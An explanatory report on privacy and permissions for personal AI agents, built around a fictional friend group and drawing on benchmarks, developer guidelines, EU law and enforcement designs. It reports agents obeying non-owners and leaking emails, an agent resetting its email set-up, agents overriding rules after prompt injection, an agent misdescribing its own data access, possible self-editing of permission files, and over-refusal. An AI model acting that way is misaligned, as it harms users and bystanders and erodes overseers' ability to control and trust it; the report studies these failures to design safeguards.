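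The requirement also needs an exception for cases like the tenant's complaint. Nora may discuss another person's affairs with a doctor, a lawyer, the police or anyone else whose role is to help her deal with such matters. She can tell her doctor, without her brother's permission, that worry about him keeps her awake. The exception depends on the recipient and the purpose, so it wouldn't cover telling Paul.

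The agent should refuse actions that approval can't make acceptable. Nora might believe that Lena wouldn't mind, but the clinic would still be releasing medical results to someone pretending to be the patient. Anthropic similarly does not want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked. The agent can often refuse part of a request and do the rest. For example, it can book one campsite weekend for Nora and explain why it won't hold the other two.

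Sometimes it is easier to change the action than to get the permission it requires. An agent needs Lena's agreement to tell Paul "Lena has a medical appointment on Thursday," but normally doesn't need it to say "Lena can't make Thursday," which is all Paul needs to know to plan a dinner.

### Explaining a friend's absence

Contextual integrity, an account of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, helps explain why those two sentences need different treatment. In her view, privacy means that information flows in line with the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, not that it stays secret or that its subject controls every use of it. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her symptoms with a specialist, but not with her employer.

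Five parameters describe a flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the condition under which it is shared, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Suppose Lena writes to Nora that she is ill and will miss the club dinner. Paul, who is counting seats, asks Nora whether Lena is coming, and Nora's agent replies that Lena is too ill to come.

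| Parameter | Lena's message to Nora | The agent's message to Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Lena | The agent, writing in Nora's name |
| Recipient | Nora, a close friend | Paul, who is organising the dinner |
| Subject | Lena | Lena |
| Type of information | Her illness | Her illness |
| Condition of transmission | In confidence, between friends | To explain an empty seat, without Lena's knowledge |

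The subject and the type of information are the same in both messages, but the other three parameters have changed. If Nora and Lena's friendship has a norm that health news stays between them, the second message breaks that norm, even though it is accurate and Nora was entitled to read the original.

Changing a single parameter can change whether the agent should send the message. If the recipient is a paramedic treating Lena, the agent should pass on what it knows. If Lena had written "please let everyone know", the condition of transmission would allow the message to Paul. Saying only that Lena can't come changes the type of information, so that message might be acceptable too. A rule that blocked all health information would stop the message to the paramedic, and a rule that allowed all messages to Nora's contacts would let the agent tell Paul about the illness.

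The framework also supports part of the everyday objection, because consent is only one of the conditions under which information may be shared. Others include confidentiality, need and legal duty, so it is often appropriate to share information without asking the person it is about. Nissenbaum also accepts that a new practice that breaks an existing norm may be justified if it serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did.

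Kolt describes a proposal for a more familiar duty of confidentiality, which would prohibit AI agents from disclosing information against the user's interests. This duty would not necessarily prevent an agent from telling Paul about Lena's illness, because doing so might not harm Nora at all.

The main difficulty in applying contextual integrity is that the agent has to know the norm. Lena's email probably doesn't say whether the news is confidential, and another friend in her position might tell everybody. The agent could study how Lena talks to other people, but then it would be collecting more information about her to protect her privacy. Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem with assistants that adapt to their surroundings, which may need to observe more to notice when the social setting has changed. A simpler default is to leave out the reason if the recipient can manage without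 it and the norm is unclear. The agent shouldn't withhold everything, because assistants in tests of disclosure have failed by sharing too little as well as too much.

An inferred fact may have no original flow to compare with a new one. For example, the agent might conclude from three clues that Lena is pregnant when she has not shared that fact in any setting. It seems reasonable to restrict the conclusion at least as tightly as the most private clue. The agent should restrict it further if it is more sensitive than any of the clues.

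Contextual integrity deals only with information, so a designer can't use it to decide whether 40 people should receive a request for a tent or how many weekends one user may hold.

### What developers' rules say about people who are not principals

A personal agent's behaviour also depends on how its developer has trained the underlying model. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to instructions from its principals, who are Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and the users. Claude should give weight to the interests of other people, such as third parties in a conversation, but not to their instructions. If Nora's agent ran on Claude, she would not be its only principal, but Paul and Lena still would not be principals. Claude should treat instructions in an email, such as Paul's request for Lena's number, as information.

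Anthropic also wants Claude to care about the wellbeing of people who aren't its principals. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. It may keep information to itself, but it should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". An agent selling Nora's bicycle could therefore keep her lowest price secret, but it shouldn't invent a rival buyer.

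The rules are less clear about whether Claude must tell Paul that it is an AI. By default, Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, but Paul isn't a user, so he would have to rely on the general rule against deception. The honesty rules cover Claude's own assertions, while the rules on avoiding harm apply when Nora asks for help deceiving someone else. A false excuse that Claude writes and signs "Nora" could plausibly fall under either.

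When a user's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Anthropic wants Claude to act like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Claude should weigh factors such as how likely and severe the harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether they consented. Claude should also hold itself to a higher standard when nobody asked for the action, so an agent that holds three campsite weekends on its own initiative needs a better justification than one that does so because Nora asked.

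These factors resemble the criteria for the five requirements, but they have no fixed weights, so a designer can't use them to predict whether Claude would tell Paul about Lena. Anthropic chose this approach deliberately. When it announced the constitution in January 2026, it explained that specific rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. It reserves fixed prohibitions for some especially high-stakes behaviour, and it warns that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. Even if Claude does consider Lena's interests, she gets no notice and no chance to object, so a considerate model can improve a permission layer but can't replace one that requires her answer.

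OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, and that a "chain of command" determines which ones apply. It also says that an agent filling in missing details should carefully control its side effects in the real world. This would presumably reduce harm to bystanders, but "side effects" also include damage to the user's own files, so the term doesn't identify whose interests count.

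The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which OpenAI has since updated, lists as an example of an execution error sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person that social media may then amplify (OpenAI, 2025). That example would cover a false rumour about Lena's pregnancy but not a true statement about her illness, so the agent would need a separate privacy rule to keep it from sharing the latter.

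### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are clearly informed, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. This does not apply if the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The 2024 text set a start date of 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in 2026, so a designer should check the current consolidated text before relying on this wording or date.

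Article 50 places the duty to give notice on the provider, such as Meta or OpenAI, not on Nora. It doesn't mention an agent that writes from its user's own email address. But Paul is interacting with an AI system in the ordinary sense, and a message from Nora's address doesn't make that obvious, so the safer design is to tell him. This would meet the notice requirement for Paul, but Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell Lena that the message mentions her.

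The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data about other people, but Article 2(2)(c) excludes processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Recital 18, part of the explanatory text before the articles, gives correspondence and keeping addresses as possible examples. Nora's dinner arrangements are probably exempt. Under the same recital, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for such processing, so her exemption doesn't automatically extend to the company that runs her agent.

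The exemption also has limits for Nora. In *Lindqvist* (2003), which concerned an earlier directive with the same exemption, a Swedish woman had published a web page about her colleagues in a church parish, mentioning that one had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The European Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover publication to an indefinite number of people on the internet. The exemption probably covers an email from Nora's agent to Paul about Lena's illness, but probably not a post of the same sentence on the club's public page. An agent connected to a mailbox Nora uses for both friends and clients is harder to classify, because the exemption covers only purely personal activity and the agent may use both kinds of message in a single task.

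## Settling conflicts when several people have a say

Suppose Nora's partner objects to the new time for the plumber. He wants Tuesday and she wants Thursday, and they share the calendar. The agent gave him a chance to object, so the change won't surprise him, but someone still has to choose a day. Before acting on either request, the agent needs to know who can give it instructions, and about what.

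### Who is a principal, and for what

A personal agent normally has one principal, its user. Other people can get a say, or try to, in three situations. The table lists a proposed division of authority for each.

| Situation | Who is a principal, and for what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A household or team shares one agent | Each member, for their own data and time; all of them, or someone they choose, for what they share | Nora and her partner each control their own mailbox and jointly control the household calendar |
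| Each person has an agent, and the agents deal with each other | Each person, for their own agent only | Paul's agent can offer Paul's Thursday evening but can't give Nora's agent orders |
| An outsider writes to the agent | The user; the outsider is a principal for nothing | A buyer tells Nora's agent to send him her address |

The same person can be a principal for one thing and an outsider for another. Nora's partner can tell a shared agent to reschedule the plumber, but he has no authority over her mailbox, even if he asks through the speaker in their kitchen. The agent therefore has to know who is speaking and what that person controls. Chen and colleagues describe voice assistants that mistook someone nearby for the user, which let that person alter a request or get at the user's information.

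### Testing agents that serve several people

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, treat a shared agent as an optimisation problem. Each of N people has a utility U, which measures how well an action serves that person, and a weight w, which sets how much that person counts. The agent should choose the permitted action that maximises

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_N U_N

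The agent may not put one person's request ahead of a conflicting request from someone with more authority, and it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorises.

The formula doesn't say whose wishes should count for more. The researchers fixed the weights and rules in advance and tested whether models followed them in three invented workplace tasks:

- **Conflicting instructions.** For example, a chief executive stops a project that an engineer wants to continue. One score measures whether the model accepts the right instructions, and another whether its answer carries them out.
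- **Access to a secret.** The agent guards something like a salary database through up to ten rounds of conversation, in which some people falsely claim authorisation or apply pressure. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised people who get nothing. The utility score is the share of authorised people who get what they ask for.
- **Meetings.** The agent has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend. In half of the 216 cases people state their constraints at the start, and in the other half the agent has to ask.

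The score for accepting instructions falls when a model accepts an invalid instruction or fails to accept a valid one. If four instructions are valid and the model accepts five, including three of the valid ones, it scores 2 × 3 / (5 + 4), or 67%. The researchers tested 26 models. The table shows scores in per cent for the four models with the highest overall averages and the one with the lowest.

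| Model | Accepting instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked the secret, but it withheld it from about 40% of the people entitled to it. Some models leaked more as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score was 99.7% in the first round and 91.1% by the tenth, so a designer who tested only single questions would have missed most of its leaks.

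Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. Llama 3 70B, for example, announced a consensus on Wednesday at 10:30 although one required participant had said he could come only at 11:00 or 14:00. To find out why the task was hard, the researchers gave four models the same constraints through a single organiser, who answered from everyone's calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 points, which suggests that the models' main difficulty was keeping track of several people. But this lets one person see all the calendars, which someone with a private appointment may not want.

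The absolute scores depend on the set-up. Another language model played the people in the access and meeting tasks, and replacing it with a weaker one lowered meeting success by 3 to 28 points. Ranking people by authority suits companies better than couples. Yang, Zhu and colleagues call their hierarchy a test setting, not a recommendation, and say that real authority should come from ownership, delegation and consent.

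### Moving the rules outside the model

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, enforce such rules with a harness, meaning software that surrounds the model. Their harness has four parts:

1. A gatekeeper looks up each person's permissions before the model runs.
2. A mediator, which uses the language model, plans how to treat each person's request, for instance by refusing it and offering something else.
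3. Separate workers, which are copies of the model, each answer one person without seeing the other people's conversations.
4. A checker, which is ordinary code, searches every reply for protected words or numbers. If it finds any in a reply to an unauthorised person, it substitutes a refusal.

The team tried the harness with four models on the access and instruction tasks. All four scored 100% on privacy, compared with 92.6% to 100% before, and utility rose by 28 to 39 points. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and fairly old model, had the largest gain in following instructions, rising 48.9 points from 42.2% to 91.2% when people's instructions were compatible. DeepSeek V4 Pro had less room to improve and rose from 93.2% to 98.2%.

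The perfect privacy score is less informative than it looks. The checker blocks replies that contain protected strings, and the test counts a leak only when a reply contains one of those same strings, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. Both would miss a paraphrase, such as "Lena is seeing a doctor on Thursday" when the protected string is "medical appointment".

Separating the conversations also barely improved DeepSeek's privacy score, which was 93.2% before the checker ran, compared with 92.6% without the harness. A model can't leak a secret it hasn't received, so some workers serving unauthorised people must have received the secret. It would be safer not to give it to those workers.

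The gain in utility is more convincing, because the checker only blocks replies and can't make them more helpful. But GPT-4.1 nano with the harness served authorised people only 59% of the time. In the access test with DeepSeek, the harness used about five times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process), although running the workers in parallel made it 11% faster.

Fan and colleagues didn't test meetings or actions that change anything outside the conversation. Their gatekeeper also needs a list of permissions written in advance. When Nora and her partner disagree about the plumber, no such list exists until they agree on how to decide.

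### Five friends choose an evening

Yang, Zhu and colleagues recommend comparing rules based on hierarchy, consent and negotiation, but leave the comparison to future work. In a hypothetical example, a shared agent is arranging dinner for Nora, Paul, Lena, Samir and Aisha. Each person scores four evenings from 0 to 10, where 0 means "I can't come". Lena has a medical appointment on Thursday evening and wants to keep it private. Paul has to work on Friday.

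| | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Paul | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Lena | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Samir | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Aisha | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 28 | 33 | 30 |

The same wishes lead to different dinners under different rules.

| Rule | Result | Who can't come | What the others learn about Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora decides | Friday | Paul | Nothing, if Nora doesn't ask about other evenings |
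| Majority of first choices | Thursday, by three votes to two | Lena | She can't come on Thursday, and they may ask why |
| Anyone may veto an evening | Wednesday, after vetoes of Thursday and Friday and a vote between the rest | Nobody | Someone blocked Thursday, and if vetoes are public, it was Lena |
| Each decides only about their own data and time | No evening yet: all five can come on Tuesday or Wednesday, four on Thursday or Friday | Depends on the evening | Only what she chooses to tell them |

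None of these rules requires Lena to mention the appointment. Others would learn about it only if the agent demanded a reason or copied one from her calendar, so the agent should do neither.

Keeping vetoes anonymous may not hide who cast them. The other four all gave Thursday at least 7, so if they compared scores, they could work out that Lena blocked it. Vetoes can also rule out every option. If people blocked every evening they scored below 5, and not just those they couldn't make, Paul would block Wednesday, three others would block Tuesday, and no evening would be left for the dinner.

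With equal weights, Thursday has the highest total, 33, even though Lena gets nothing. If everyone must be able to come, Wednesday wins with 28. Adding up scores also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Nora could lower her score for Thursday from 7 to 3, which would cut its total to 29 and make Friday the winner. An agent that put her wishes first might do this without being told to.

Under the last rule in the table, Lena decides only whether she will come on Thursday, whereas a veto would let her stop the other four from meeting without her. The rule protects her time and her information but doesn't choose an evening, so the friends have to combine it with another rule. The agent could privately collect everyone's availability and scores, keep the evenings that suit all five, and announce only the one with the highest total. The friends would then learn little more than that they can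 all come on Wednesday.

Proposing one evening at a time is simpler but reveals more. If the agent picks evenings in random order and stops at the first one that everyone accepts, it has a one-in-three chance of asking about Thursday before Tuesday or Wednesday, and Lena will have to refuse. It will also settle on Tuesday half the time, although most of the group prefers Wednesday.

Privacy from the group also depends on whose agent it is. If it is Nora's personal agent, Nora can probably read everything Lena tells it, so Lena should tell it only which evenings she is free, or answer yes or no to each proposal.

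The right rule for a decision depends on who bears its consequences. Nora can reasonably choose the restaurant if she is paying for everyone. A majority can choose the film, because those who are outvoted lose only an evening. Each tenant needs a veto over signing a joint lease, since each will owe the rent. Whatever rule a group uses, each member should keep control of their own mailbox and medical information.

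Ordinary software should count the votes and compare the final booking with everyone's availability. Chen and colleagues found no demonstrated method that reliably turns several people's wishes into a workable, fair plan. They cite a test of group travel planning in which agents missed some people's preferences, broke the group's constraints and served some members better than others.

### When each person has an agent

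Suppose Nora's agent is selling her bicycle and a buyer's agent is bargaining for it. Nora will accept $150 but hopes for more. The buyer's agent asks for her lowest price and says its user must decide within ten minutes. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, a 2026 paper, calls this kind of situation the "multi-party loyalty problem". Nora's agent should protect her private information, hold to her stated position under pressure and decline requests she hasn't authorised. Helpfulness tests can miss failures here because they count helping the other side as a success.

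An agent can also be too defensive. If Nora wants the buyer to know when he can collect the bicycle, an agent that refuses to tell him may lose her the sale. Chen and colleagues describe a tested safeguard that gives priority to the user's briefing, private limits and stated positions, and helps the agent distinguish its user from other readers. There was still a trade-off between protecting the user and answering legitimate requests. If 80 of 100 questions from buyers are harmless, an agent that refuses all 100 leaks nothing but wrongly refuses 80. A designer therefore has to measure wrongful refusals as well as leaks.

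The number of deals an agent closes is a poor measure of loyalty too. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests five duties taken from agency law:

- loyalty, which means never accepting terms worse than the user's limit
- obedience, which means staying within the authority the user granted and asking before exceeding it
- confidentiality about the user's limit, weaknesses and sensitive facts
- candour, which means making no false factual claims for the user
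- diligence, which means pursuing other remedies when the opposing side stonewalls

If the buyer can't pay more than $130, the right result is no sale. An agent that agreed to $130 would raise the agreement rate but fail Nora. The benchmark counts a negotiation as a "faithful success" if the outcome is right and the agent kept the duties of loyalty, obedience and confidentiality. It reports candour separately, but that rate measures only whether the agent misreports an offer to its own user. A designer who cares about the buyer needs a separate test of whether the agent misleads them.

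### When an outsider gives the orders

If an agent obeys outsiders, they don't have to bargain with it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let 20 AI researchers interact with a group of agents for two weeks and encouraged them to try to break the agents. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. It also had email, a chat channel and almost unrestricted use of its own virtual computer.

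In one series of tests, agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, including some that didn't benefit the owner. They refused mainly when a request looked suspicious. One researcher complained to an agent about a privacy breach, told it time was short, and got a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. He then got the text of nine others' messages. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when a non-owner asked for it directly, but forwarded the whole email that contained it.

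The agents seem to have judged requests by how harmful they looked, when they should also have checked whether the person making them had any authority. For example, a request to list recent emails sounds routine, but it is routine only if the owner makes it.

Shapira and colleagues show that such failures can happen, but they weren't trying to estimate how often. The software was at an early stage, and the agents had no restrictions on their tools. The agents also resisted some attempts at manipulation. A consumer product with narrower permissions might do better, but the same weakness would matter wherever an agent reads messages from strangers.

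In one failure, the agent asked for confirmation, but from someone who had no right to give it. A non-owner had told the agent a secret and wanted it to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting messages, so it suggested resetting its entire email set-up, and went ahead after checking twice that she wanted this. The reset cut the agent off from its email and the owner had to reinstall the software, but the secret message was still in the online mailbox.

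### Checking an approval at its source

An agent can make the same mistake when another agent relays the answer. Suppose Paul's agent writes to Nora's, "Lena says you can give me her number." Nora's agent may be able to confirm that Paul's agent sent the message, but it can't tell from the message whether Lena said this, whether she meant Paul alone, or whether she has since changed her mind. The message could be wrong even if nobody is lying, because Lena may have written "we should all swap numbers some time" and Paul's agent may have summarised that as consent.

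An approval can be misreported each time one agent relays it to another. If each agent passes on approvals correctly 95% of the time, an illustrative figure, about 86% will still be correct after three relays. Hearing about an approval from several agents doesn't confirm it if they all got it from one source. For example, Nora's agent might tell Samir's that Lena has agreed, hear it back the next day and treat it as confirmation.

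Chen and colleagues cite a study of agents working for different people in which an invalid approval led to a booking and planted evidence led to a binding transaction. A test that checked only whether the booking went through could have recorded a success despite the invalid approval. The review found no control that has been shown to reliably prevent such failures all the way from the first request to the final action.

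Agency law also looks to the source, since an agent can't create ostensible authority just by claiming to have it.

To check Lena's approval, Nora or her agent should contact Lena using details they already have, not an address or link in the relayed message. As with any prior agreement, the question should name the recipient and the purpose. Before sending the number, the software should also check that Lena hasn't withdrawn her agreement. If Lena has authorised her own agent to answer such questions, a credential that records who authorised what could make the check automatic.

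Nora's agent can accept some messages from other agents without checking them. If Paul's agent reports that Paul is free on Wednesday, it is speaking only for Paul, and a mistake would do little harm. But if it reports that all five friends have agreed to split a non-refundable $200 deposit, Nora's agent should get an answer from each of them before it pays.

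## Writing and enforcing the permission rules

"Get an answer from all five friends before paying the deposit" is clear to Nora, but software can't enforce it as written. Someone has to specify which tool calls count as paying, what counts as an answer and what the agent should do if Samir never replies. The designer also has to decide where the check runs, because the agent might ignore or rewrite a rule it can access.

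### The parts of a rule

A usable rule has eight parts. The table shows them for a rule that requires Nora's agent to get Lena's agreement before giving out Lena's phone number.

| Part | What it specifies | Rule for Lena's number |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The tool call that the rule covers | Send a message |
| Data | The information the call may use | One phone number from Nora's contacts |
| Recipient | Who may receive it | The person Lena named when she agreed |
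| Number of people | How many it may reach | One |
| Amount | How much the agent may spend, use up or hand over | One number, sent once |
| Time limit | When the permission ends | Seven days after Lena agreed |
| Condition | What must be true beforehand | The software has a record of her agreement |
| On failure | What happens if a check fails or can't run | Hold the message and tell Nora whose agreement is missing |

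Designers can easily forget the last part. If the record of agreements is offline, sending the message anyway gives Lena no protection, while holding it may only delay a lift. Holding is usually safer for other people, but holding a cancellation leaves Paul waiting in a restaurant. The agent's explanation of a failure can also reveal private information. If it says "I can't discuss Lena's clinic appointment," Paul learns exactly what the rule should have kept from him. The agent should instead explain the problem to Nora and tell Paul only that it will check with her.

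Software must be able to look up whatever a condition refers to. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) points out that terms such as "sensitive data" and "private emails" can mean different things in different contexts. Code can compare a draft with the phone numbers in Nora's contacts, but it can't look up what Lena would mind. A designer can sometimes avoid a vague condition by narrowing the action. For example, the agent could answer questions about dinner by filling in the date, time and place in a fixed sentence, and need Nora's approval for any other wording.

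Rules also overlap. A message that invites Paul to dinner and includes Lena's number falls under a rule about invitations and another about phone numbers. The software should apply every rule that matches, with the strictest taking precedence, and block any call that matches none.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* applies it to agents in Windows. An agent must never have more rights than the user who started it, and its privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound".

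The ceiling does little to protect other people, because Nora is entitled to read everything her friends have sent her. Narrow privileges protect them better. To propose an evening, the agent needs to know when Nora is busy but not why. If the calendar service shares only her free and busy times, the agent can't learn about the hospital appointment from her calendar and tell Paul, even if somebody tricks it. It also can't learn from the calendar that she is driving Lena to a clinic.

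South and colleagues distinguish resource scoping, which limits the data and tools an agent can use, from task scoping, which limits the jobs it can do. They recommend resource scoping as the foundation. A designer can list resources, ordinary software can enforce the list, and the limits still hold if an attacker manipulates the model. A task such as "arrange dinner" is harder to describe as a set of permitted operations. But resource limits alone don't protect Lena's privacy, because the agent uses the same mailbox and the same right to send whether it is inviting Paul or telling him about her illness.

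An agent may also be able to read more than its list of connected apps suggests. In a Reuters report published by The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d!*, a Meta employee said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she was sure she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones, which can show text from many apps. Reuters reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. Meta called the cases Reuters had found "isolated incidents" and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant.

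Even if the employee had granted the permission without noticing, her sister had no part in granting it. A designer should therefore list every way other people's words can reach the agent, including notifications and screenshots.

### Enforcing rules outside the model

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it in plain language in the model's instructions. Plain language can also capture exceptions that are hard to code. But Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* warns that such instructions only influence behaviour. A prompt injection can override them, and the model can also take an unsafe action without any attack. Cloudflare sells security services, so it has an interest in saying this, but South and colleagues also conclude that plain-language limits aren't reliable enough to use alone.

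A model that usually follows an instruction can still violate it often if the instruction applies to many messages. Suppose the model follows an instruction 99% of the time and the instruction applies to 60 messages a week. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a week is about 45%. Code that compares each recipient's address with a list gives the same result every time.

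The code also has to run somewhere the agent can't change it. Microsoft describes a control within the agent's reach as "just one tool call away from being bypassed". If Nora's permission settings were in a file the agent could edit, the agent might change "ask" to "allow" to finish a task. This is a practical concern for Muse, which, according to Sheasha, builds its own tools and edits itself.

A designer can enforce rules at three points outside the model. The service can reject a token whose scope doesn't cover the request. The agent's software can check each tool call, including the recipient and the wording. The network can refuse connections to unknown computers. NemoClaw, for example, blocks every connection its policy doesn't list, and its rules specify the destination, the program making the connection and the type of request (NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making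 arbitrary outbound* (2026)). Such a rule could stop an agent from uploading Nora's contacts to a stranger's server, even if a bug let the upload past the tool-call check. It couldn't distinguish an invitation from a leak of those contacts if the agent sent both through her usual email service.

Moving a rule outside the model makes it harder to break, but doesn't give the software any more information. None of the three checks can detect that Lena told Nora something in confidence unless somebody has recorded it.

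### Credentials that name the user and the agent

South and colleagues propose extending OAuth 2.0 and a related login standard, OpenID Connect, so that a service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what that person has allowed. The process has four steps:

1. Nora logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token identifying her.
2. She registers her agent, which gets its own token with a unique identifier and, if useful, a description of its abilities and limits.
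3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and states the agent's scope, when the permission expires and how she can revoke it.
4. The agent presents its credentials, and the service checks the signatures, scope and expiry date before granting access.

Because Nora signs the delegation token, the agent can't widen the token's scope without invalidating her signature. If she sets the token to expire after Thursday's dinner and forgets to disconnect the agent, it still can't use the token to message anyone in November. She can also issue separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service can reject an attempt to use a client's documents to fill in a personal form. Expiry and revocation don't delete what the agent has already read.

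The service also gets information it can use to protect other customers. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). With delegation tokens linked to verified people, a service like Resy could admit agents but limit each person to one table per evening, however many agents they run. The limit would protect other diners even from users whose own agents have no such rule.

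The proposal creates a privacy risk, because a central identity provider may be able to track an agent across services. South and colleagues suggest credentials that disclose only the facts a service needs, but acknowledge that these are harder to deploy widely. The delegation token, like an ordinary access token, records only Nora's permission. A designer would need a second credential, signed by Lena, to prove that she had agreed to anything.

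Permission to make payments should be narrower than a general right to spend. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol expresses the user's permission as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. If the seller later raises the price, the mandate should no longer match the transaction. *Provable Authority* proposes a protocol that also reserves money against individual and total limits before issuing a single-use credential.

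Setting the money aside prevents overspending when payments overlap. Suppose the agent has $60 left to spend and starts two $40 purchases at the same moment. If the system checks each purchase against the full $60, it approves both. If it reserves $40 for the first purchase, only $20 remains and it rejects the second.

### Limits on sending, spending and timing

Reading, drafting and sending messages should each require a separate permission. An agent that can draft but not send leaves its drafts for Nora to send. If an email service combines drafting and sending in one scope, the agent's own software has to enforce the difference. Designers can also divide the sending permission, for example by letting an agent reply only to people who have already written to Nora, which prevents it from sending requests to strangers.

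A cap on recipients has to limit the total over a period as well as the number per message. With a limit of five people per message and no weekly limit, the agent could ask 40 club members for a tent in eight messages. The software also has to count people, not addresses, because one mailing-list address can reach the whole club. If it can't find out how many people are on a list, it should treat the list as exceeding the cap.

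Per-purchase spending caps need to be paired with a cap on total spending, since ten purchases within a $50 limit can still cost $500. Neither cap restricts what an agent can take for free. An agent with a budget of zero could still hold every free campsite reservation it found, so reservations need their own limit.

Delayed sending helps Nora only if she checks the pending message before it goes out. In a hypothetical example, if she notices 30% of pending messages within ten minutes and catches 60% of the errors in those she reads, a ten-minute delay stops 18% of errors. If she notices 90% within eight hours, an eight-hour delay stops 54%, but the message may arrive too late to be useful. A delay gives Paul no chance to object, because he can't see the message while it waits. It can also harm other people if the agent keeps a campsite reserved in the meantime, since they can't book it.

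Finally, the software should log each action, the rule that allowed it, the recipient and the source of the information. Microsoft wants Windows to be able to verify agents' actions with a tamper-evident log. Each entry in such a log can include a code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone later changes an entry, it will no longer match the code in the next one.

An agent's own account of its actions is no substitute for a log. When the columnist Jason Aten asked Muse how it had obtained his text messages, it replied that it was syncing notifications from his devices. Meta's David Singleton said this explanation was wrong, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. A log written outside the model would be better evidence for both Aten and Meta. It should record that the agent sent Lena's phone number to Paul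 but omit the number itself, because her details could otherwise leak from the log too.

### From a sentence to code

Nora is unlikely to write formal rules herself. South and colleagues suggest that she describe her wishes in ordinary language, have a language model translate them into a structured policy, and review the result. In their example, a user allows access to directories about "projectAlpha" but not to financial folders, and the resulting policy explicitly denies access to "financials2023". Unless the policy also blocks everything it doesn't list, the agent could open next year's financial folder. South and colleagues leave the reliability of such translations to future work.

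*Progent* (2025) describes a policy language for tool calls. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the details the agent fills in, such as allowing "send email" only if the recipient is Paul. Ordinary software then applies the rules to each call, so a persuasive email can't change whether a given call is allowed. The software blocks any call that matches no rule.

This guarantee covers only the comparison, not the choice of rules. An agent's needs change during a task, so after each step Progent uses a language model to propose a new policy based on the previous one and the latest tool result, which may contain text from an outsider. A designer who wants firm limits should therefore prevent these updates from changing some rules, such as the ones protecting Lena's number.

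*NOMOS* (2026) describes a typical failure that such gates should prevent, in which an agent completes the visible task while silently breaking the policy. It compiles written policies into fixed, automatic checks. It compares this approach with PolicyGuard, which has a language model read the whole conversation before every action that changes something. In a NOMOS test with 250 simulated airline tasks, a reimplementation of PolicyGuard made 347 of these model checks and increased the average running time by 74%. A fixed check took microseconds and needed no extra model calls.

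Checking with a language model is slower, but it might detect that "she'll be skipping the wine for a while" reveals a pregnancy, which a rule about addresses and phone numbers would miss. A designer can run the fixed checks first and use the model only for free text.

Apart from their effect on running time, strict rules can also reduce the number of tasks completed. Suppose they wrongly block 2% of calls and a task takes 15 calls. If the blocks are independent, about 26% of tasks will have at least one call wrongly blocked. Some of those tasks will recover, perhaps because Nora steps in, and others will fail.

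Counting only completed tasks would make the rules look worse than they are. In another illustrative case, an agent without rules completes 90 of 100 tasks but breaks the policy in 15 of those. With rules, it completes 80 and breaks the policy in one, so the number of tasks completed within the policy rises from 75 to 79.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tries to reduce the trade-off between control and usefulness. An agent with a fixed set of tools is easier to control but can't combine them freely. The paper instead has the agent write programs in a language that attaches a type to every value, and uses those types to express the policy. In Nora's case, a function that writes to Paul might accept only text with the type "shareable". A program that passed it text from Lena's private messages would fail the type check. This protects Lena only if somebody has assigned the right types.

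### How Muse enforces its rules

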